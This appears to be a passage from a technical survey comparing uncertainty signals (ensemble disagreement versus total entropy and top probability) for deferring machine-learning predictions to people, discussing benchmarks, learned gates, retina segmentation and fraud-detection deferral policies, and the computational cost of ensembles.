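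Even a fair detection score doesn't show that an alarm came in time. To find out, researchers have to act on the alarm and compare the outcome with that of letting the agent continue, as the ReDAct and web-agent studies did. Among the studies of robot monitors, the one by Huang and colleagues came closest to this test. During further training in simulation, they ended runs that ActProbe flagged as likely to fail and started new ones, and the policy reached the same success rate with 2.9 times fewer interactions. But a false alarm in simulation wastes only part of a run, and restarting undoes all the damage. If a physical robot were holding a glass over a stone floor, a false alarm could do more harm, and restarting wouldn't undo the damage if the glass broke.

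## Direct comparisons with entropy and variance

Many of the gains in earlier sections could come from using several models rather than from measuring how much they disagree. Only a comparison that keeps the models fixed and varies the signal can separate the two effects.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison should keep the predictor the same and test the signal against two first-order baselines, the total entropy and the top probability of the averaged prediction. These baselines rank all cases in the same order when there are two outcomes, but they can differ when there are three or more. For example, a prediction of (0.5, 0.5, 0) has an entropy of 1 bit and a 50 percent chance of error, while (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has an entropy of 1.37 bits and a 40 percent chance of error. If all mistakes count equally, the system should defer the first case before the second, but total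 entropy ranks them the other way. A signal that outperforms only total entropy may therefore do so because total entropy does not suit the loss.

Signals also have to be compared at equal coverage, since almost any useful signal leaves fewer errors when it defers 30 percent of cases than when it defers 10 percent. The area under a curve avoids this problem by averaging over all levels of coverage, but it includes levels that no operator would use.

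Researchers also need separate data for setting thresholds and choosing between signals. With 160 accepted cases and a true error rate of 5 percent, chance typically moves the measured rate by about 1.7 percentage points. If several equally good signals are compared on one test set, the one that scores best will therefore often look better than it is.

Comparisons should report results for familiar and shifted inputs separately. If a test set includes unfamiliar images that the model can't classify, a signal can score well just by detecting those images. An operator whose inputs are nearly all familiar would gain little from such a signal.

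### Six measures of disagreement on the same forecasts

In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty measures on the same forecasts. They produced several forecasts per image with each of six methods: ordinary deep ensembles, dropout, a Bayesian network, and three ensembles that need less computation because they fit several members into one network. They trained each kind of model ten times.

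Three of their measures weight the forecasts equally: mutual information, member variance (summed over the classes) and the Wasserstein spread. The other three use a credal set made from the lowest and highest probability of each class. These are the entropy difference, the generalised Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision.

The score for selective prediction was the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy on the accepted images against the share rejected, so a higher score is better. The table gives averages over the six kinds of model for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and Camelyon17 (microscope images of tissue from five Dutch medical centres). The shifted images in Camelyon17 came from two centres whose scanners produced none of the training images. The last column gives the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from those in SVHN,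 a collection of images of house numbers.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | Camelyon17, familiar | Camelyon17, shifted | Detecting SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.9807 | 0.9602 | 0.9637 | 0.766 |
| Member variance | 0.9815 | 0.9625 | 0.9669 | 0.769 |
| Wasserstein spread | 0.9823 | 0.9633 | 0.9683 | 0.817 |
| Entropy difference | 0.9764 | 0.9594 | 0.9613 | 0.780 |
| Generalised Hartley | 0.9822 | 0.9633 | 0.9680 | 0.830 |
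| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.9819 | 0.9633 | 0.9680 | 0.804 |

On CIFAR-10, the scores ranged from 0.976 to 0.982. They look more similar than they are because accuracy was already high before the models rejected anything. If a network classifies 93 percent of images correctly, rejecting images at random gives an area of 0.93, and a perfect ranking gives about 0.997. The spread between the measures would then be about 9 percent of the possible range, or about 2 percent excluding the entropy difference.

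The Wasserstein spread won the most statistical comparisons on all four selective prediction tests, including one on ship photographs. The differences were small but consistent across the ten runs. On CIFAR-10, it produced 1.6 fewer errors per 1,000 accepted images than mutual information, averaged over all rejection rates. The choice of measure mattered more for detecting unfamiliar images, where the generalised Hartley measure scored 0.065 higher than mutual information.

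Every measure scored slightly higher on the shifted tissue images than on the familiar ones. The new scanners evidently did not make the task harder for these models, so the result is weak evidence about deferral under shifts that do make it harder.

All six measures are epistemic, so Wang and colleagues did not test total entropy or the top probability. Their experiment can help an operator choose among measures of disagreement, but it doesn't show whether disagreement is better than a first-order signal.

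### Disagreement against total uncertainty

The benchmark by Paplhám and colleagues does allow that comparison. They tested fourteen methods on images that many people had labelled. One data set, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If 45 of 50 people called an image a cat, the researchers treated the true probability of "cat" as 0.9. They could then calculate the regret on each image, which ordinary data sets with one label per image don't allow.

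They scored how well each signal ranked the images by risk (the expected loss) and by regret. A score of 0 means a perfect ranking, and 1 means a random one. The scores come from the same networks and predictions, so any differences between them come from the choice of signal. Each pair in the table gives the score for disagreement, then for total uncertainty. For these methods, total uncertainty is total entropy under logarithmic loss, and one minus the top probability when every mistake counts as 1.

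| Method | Risk, log loss | Regret, log loss | Risk, mistakes count 1 | Regret, mistakes count 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.495 / 0.461 | 0.478 / 0.450 | 0.616 / 0.275 | 0.347 / 0.066 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.474 / 0.456 | 0.457 / 0.441 | 0.550 / 0.236 | 0.353 / 0.081 |
| Dropout (10 percent) | 0.573 / 0.532 | 0.540 / 0.501 | 0.922 / 0.336 | 0.868 / 0.100 |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.506 / 0.495 | 0.476 / 0.466 | 0.981 / 0.315 | 0.969 / 0.103 |

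Total uncertainty was better in all sixteen comparisons. Across the fourteen methods, it matched or beat the epistemic score for ranking risk under every loss tested. This is expected because risk includes noise as well as regret. But total uncertainty was usually better at ranking regret too, which is the quantity that disagreement is supposed to estimate. Under squared error on the probabilities (the Brier loss), the one exception was an ensemble that shares part of its network, which scored 0.186 with disagreement and 0.193 with total uncertainty.

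Ties cause the large gaps in the last two columns. When every mistake counts as 1, the epistemic score is zero wherever the members all favour the same label, as in case C. With light dropout, most images tie at zero for this reason, so the ranking is close to random.

Total uncertainty probably did better on regret partly because of the data. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up 69 percent of the true risk under logarithmic loss, and the rank correlation between regret and risk was 0.99, so a signal that ranks one well almost has to rank the other well. The average entropy of the members, which researchers usually call aleatoric uncertainty, also helped to locate regret. A network trained on one label per image tends to be uncertain where it is likely to be wrong, whatever the cause.

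Paplhám and colleagues point out that true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be correlated. On CIFAR-10H, the rank correlation between the best achievable loss and the regret was 0.87, so accurate estimates of the two should also correlate strongly there. High correlations alone therefore do not show that a method has failed to separate the two, which is how Mucsányi and colleagues interpreted the high correlations they found between aleatoric and epistemic estimates.

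The human labels only approximate the true probabilities, because people can share a mistake. The regret in this benchmark also includes errors that more data would not fix, such as those from a network too simple for the task. Including these errors makes the benchmark a hard test of disagreement between ensemble members, which tends to miss errors that all members make. It also makes the benchmark relevant to deferral, because a person can correct these errors too.

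### Results on ImageNet

A single network's confidence remains hard to beat on larger images. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for uncertainty methods and uses it for a benchmark on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The paper describes the single-network baseline as "highly competitive" for selective prediction. The methods that beat it include both credal and distribution-based ones, which suggests that how the members are built matters more than how the system represents their disagreement.

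Hofman and colleagues rejected images by total uncertainty wherever a method defined it. The methods that beat the single network therefore generally used several forecasts and a first-order score, so these gains are not evidence for second-order signals. For unfamiliar images, they used epistemic uncertainty instead, and the best ensemble and credal methods clearly outperformed the single network.

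Evidential networks did worse than the single network in selective prediction and were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10H, however, they had the best score for ranking both risk and regret under logarithmic loss. These results can both hold because that score is adjusted to measure only the ranking, not how often or how badly a network errs. The evidential networks there classified 90.3 percent of images correctly, compared with 95.9 percent for the deep ensemble. Without the adjustment, their area under the regret-coverage curve was 0.81, the largest of the fourteen methods, compared with 0.14 for the ensemble. Researchers need the adjustment to compare signals, but an operator choosing a whole system needs the unadjusted figures.

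The two benchmarks are not independent. They share two authors, and Paplhám and colleagues used the same library and some of its trained networks.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task

How well a method detects unfamiliar images is a poor guide to how well it finds avoidable errors. On CIFAR-10H, Paplhám and colleagues ranked the fourteen methods by how well their epistemic scores performed each task. Under logarithmic loss, the regret ranking had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ranking for detecting similar but unfamiliar images, and 0.04 with the ranking for very different ones. Its correlation with the selective risk ranking was 0.96. Chance differences between training runs can't explain the low correlations, because two runs of the regret test had a correlation of 0.93.

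Even with perfect information, the tasks call for different signals. Let p_new(x) be how often input x occurs among unfamiliar inputs, and p_old(x) how often it occurs among familiar ones. The best detector of unfamiliar inputs ranks them by

p_new(x) / p_old(x)

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more unfamiliar inputs than the likelihood ratio at a given rate of false alarms. The ratio does not include the model's prediction or the loss from a mistake. If a cat classifier is shown a new breed, for example, the ratio may be high even though the classifier is right and a helper could add nothing.

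A simulated example with known probabilities shows that the ideal signals for two tasks can select very different inputs. Each task's signal selected 20 percent of the inputs to defer, flag or send for labelling. Of the inputs selected by either the selective risk signal or the regret signal, 26 percent were selected by both. For selective risk and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, this overlap was at most 1 percent.

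The choice of loss also matters, as it did in case C. On CIFAR-10H, rankings of the methods by regret under different losses correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44. A second-order signal that does well on one kind of decision may therefore do badly on another, even with the same images.

### When risk and regret come apart

A second-order signal is most likely to help when much of the risk is noise, because deferring on total uncertainty then sends the helper many cases that nobody can decide well. Paplhám and colleagues created such conditions by training networks on the full distribution of human labels instead of one label per image. On eight image collections from fields such as microscopy and botany, this lowered regret's typical share of the risk from 59 to 37 percent and the typical correlation between risk and regret from 0.95 to 0.76.

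Risk and regret differed clearly on two of these collections, Pig and Treeversity#6. A weighted sum of the aleatoric and epistemic estimates should help on these two, because it is the best possible signal under the theorem on combined limits if the estimates are accurate. To test this, Paplhám and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of the best achievable combinations of coverage, risk and regret. A gap of 0 is optimal, and 1 corresponds to random deferral.

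For the typical method, the best weighted sum had a gap only 4 percent smaller than the best single estimate on Pig, and 9 percent smaller on Treeversity#6. The remaining gaps were large, at 0.40 and 0.28. A few methods gained more, up to 22 percent for BatchEnsemble on Treeversity#6. But the researchers chose the weights on the test images, which favours the combination. An operator who chose them on other data would probably gain less.

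The gains may be small because current estimates are too inaccurate for the weights to matter, or because the two signals rarely diverge in the data. The large remaining gaps on Pig and Treeversity#6 support the first explanation, and the high correlations on most other collections support the second. More data sets with repeated labels could show which explanation matters more.

### Rules that combine signals

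A system can learn from its own past errors instead of relying on weights chosen by hand. *DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues) trains a small second network, called a gate, to predict whether an ensemble's answer is wrong. The gate receives two numbers for each medical image and learns from a separate set of images with known diagnoses. Across twelve data sets, it reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by 68.2 percent on average compared with a standard ensemble.

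According to the paper's formulas, the gate's two inputs are the top probability and the entropy of the averaged prediction, although the paper describes them as the ensemble's confidence and its internal disagreement, or variance. Because both inputs are first-order, the gate would receive 0.8 and 0.72 bits for the folders in both case A and case B, so it couldn't distinguish five identical forecasts from four that contradict a fifth.

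With only two possible diagnoses, the top probability determines the entropy, so the gate effectively has one input. It could then improve on a simple confidence threshold only if errors sometimes became more common as confidence rose, or if the two systems averaged their members differently. Nguyen Hong and colleagues allow unequal weights for the members, which may explain part of the gain. They did not test a gate that receives confidence alone, so the contribution of entropy is unknown.

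The improvement was also less consistent at the chosen thresholds. On scans for bleeding in the brain, the five-member version of DEGRE rejected 7.4 percent and was right on 95.4 percent of the rest. A baseline that uses training dynamics reached the same accuracy while rejecting only 6.2 percent, although its area was five times as large. DEGRE did better on lung scans for COVID-19, rejecting 4.3 percent compared with 7.8 percent for the standard ensemble, with nearly equal accuracy on the rest.

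A simpler combination multiplies the two signals. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, used it for a network that marks blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The network decides for every pixel whether it belongs to a vessel, and the system can pass individual pixels to a person. The score is

s = u · (1 − c), where c = 2 · |p − 0.5|

Here p is the average probability that the pixel belongs to a vessel, and u measures how much the forecasts vary. If two pixels both have a u of 0.05, but the first has a p of 0.52 and the second a p of 0.92, they score 0.048 and 0.008, so the system defers the first.

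Maganti produced the varying forecasts in two ways. The first used dropout, with mutual information as u. The second flipped and rotated the photograph, ran the same network on each version and took the variance of the results. This second method tests the network's sensitivity to an irrelevant change, much as rewording a question does for a language model. The table gives results for one fixed threshold per rule, which Maganti chose on separate photographs.

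| Signal | Pixels deferred | Reduction in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, mutual information only | 33.4% | 26.5% |
| Dropout, multiplied by lack of confidence | 10.9% | 48.8% |
| Flips and rotations, variance only | 13.2% | 55.1% |
| Flips and rotations, multiplied by lack of confidence | 12.1% | 55.1% |

With dropout, the combination was far better than mutual information alone, and it was still better when both deferred the same share of pixels. When each deferred 10 percent, the combination reduced the error rate by 38.6 percent, compared with 14.7 percent for mutual information alone. With flips and rotations, the combination removed the same share of errors and deferred slightly fewer pixels.

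The test leaves out the most important comparison, lack of confidence alone. For a yes-or-no decision, ranking pixels by 1 − c is the same as ranking them by the chance of error, as Chow's rule does. The first-order factor may have produced all the improvement with dropout. Maganti also gave the ordinary network an AUROC of 0.500, the score for guessing, as if it had no uncertainty signal, though its own probability would have provided one without extra computation.

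The variation between flipped and rotated versions detected errors with an AUROC of 0.881, while dropout reached 0.722 in the main experiment. In a separate test of how many passes dropout needs, thirty passes reached 0.838. The lead of flips and rotations could therefore be 0.16 or 0.04, depending on which dropout result is used. The test set had only 20 photographs, so an operator should not rely on the exact difference.

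### Changing the deferral policy when conditions change

A rule learned from past errors can fail when new cases no longer resemble the old ones. DEGRE's gate has this weakness, as its creators acknowledge, and so do methods that learn from a helper's track record. A generic uncertainty score doesn't depend on such records, so it might be more reliable on unfamiliar cases. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested this idea on a large collection of eye data, with both familiar and shifted inputs, and concluded that uncertainty methods "may be a promising choice" for deferral. It compared learned rules with unlearned ones, and an unlearned rule can use either first-order or second-order uncertainty.

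Generic scores can fail under shift as well. When Maganti applied the retina network to photographs from two other collections, its overlap with the correct vessels fell from 0.79 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect. The uncertainty score's AUROC for errors hardly changed, from 0.850 to 0.846 on one collection and 0.835 on the other. Mild artificial blur and noise had much larger effects, lowering the overlap from 0.76 to 0.52 and the AUROC from 0.765 to 0.648. Deferral reduced the error rate by 45.6 percent without the blur and noise, but by only 7.9 percent with them.

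Those last two figures come from a rule that defers a fixed share of the pixels in each photograph. This keeps the reviewer's workload predictable, but the rule can't defer more pixels when the whole photograph is difficult. A fixed threshold on uncertainty can, but it may defer more than the reviewer can handle. Maganti suggests checking the AUROC on a small set of labelled cases after deployment and passing whole images to a person if it falls below about 0.70.

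Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, extend the idea of switching rules by using epistemic uncertainty to choose between deferral policies, rather than to decide directly which cases to defer. In tests on fraud detection, their two methods outperformed leading alternatives and improved calibration. The methods also account for unequal losses, limits on how many cases people can review and a shortage of past human decisions to learn from.

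A numerical example shows when switching between policies could help. Suppose a learned policy has an average loss of 0.04 on familiar transactions and 0.20 on unfamiliar ones. A cautious policy, which sends more cases to analysts, has an average loss of 0.08 on both. A detector catches 80 percent of unfamiliar transactions and wrongly flags 10 percent of familiar ones. The system uses the cautious policy whenever the detector flags a transaction.

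| Share of unfamiliar transactions | Learned policy only | Cautious policy only | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.042 | 0.080 | 0.045 |
| 4% | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.046 |
| 10% | 0.056 | 0.080 | 0.050 |
| 30% | 0.088 | 0.080 | 0.062 |

Switching is worthwhile only if more than 4 percent of transactions are unfamiliar. Below that, false alarms lose more than the detector saves. Second-order signals are better suited to this use than to ordinary selective prediction, because it depends on detecting unfamiliar inputs, where the best disagreement measures have a clearer advantage over a single network. To credit that advantage to disagreement in a fraud system, researchers would need to compare a switch based on disagreement with one based on the total entropy of the same models.

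### The cost of several models

An ensemble of M networks needs about M times as much computation as one network, both in training and for every decision. Once the ensemble has run, calculating mutual information takes almost no more computation than calculating total entropy. Computation therefore matters when deciding whether to use several models, but it is rarely a reason to choose one kind of signal over the other.

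The generalised Hartley measure is an exception because it requires a calculation for every subset of the possible classes. Ten classes have 1,024 subsets, and twenty have about a million. The exact calculation is impossible for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Wang and colleagues suggest maximum mean imprecision as an alternative because it has an upper bound that is quick to compute. On SVHN, the AUROC of the exact version of that measure was 0.027 lower than that of the generalised Hartley measure.

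In Maganti's experiment, an ordinary prediction took 0.08 seconds per photograph. Flips and rotations took 0.86 seconds, thirty dropout passes took 2.65 seconds, and five separate networks took 3.90 seconds. Five networks should need only about five times as long as one, so the 3.90 seconds probably includes much avoidable overhead. The five networks were the slowest method, but their AUROC for errors was 0.833, below the 0.881 for flips and rotations.

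Approximating an ensemble to save computation can reduce accuracy. In the CIFAR-10H benchmark, BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, ranked its own risky cases about as well as the deep ensemble did. But it classified 93.6 percent of images correctly, compared with 95.9 percent for the deep ensemble and about 94.9 percent for an ordinary single network.

A learned rule might reduce the number of networks needed. Nguyen Hong and colleagues report that, on scans for bleeding in the brain, DEGRE with three members had an area seven times smaller than a standard ensemble with five. However, the standard ensemble did worse with five members (0.0221) than with three (0.0087), and DEGRE's area of 0.0031 was 2.8 times smaller than that of the three-member ensemble. This is still a large gain, but it comes from the learned rule, which requires labelled cases instead of extra networks.

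Whether it is worth running several models depends on how much harm a mistake does. In Rabanser's tests on photographs of 100 kinds of object, an ensemble of ten networks at 80 percent coverage would make about 21 fewer errors per 1,000 photographs than a single network. It would need 9,000 extra passes to do so, or about 430 for each error avoided. That extra computation is worthwhile if an error means a missed cancer, but probably not if it means a mislabelled holiday photograph.

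An operator can save computation by running one network on every case and the rest of the ensemble only when the first is uncertain. If 30 percent of cases need all five members, the average falls from 5 passes per case to 2.2. But the other members never run on the cases where the first network is confidently wrong, and Hamidieh and colleagues' results with language models suggest that a second opinion is most useful on those cases.
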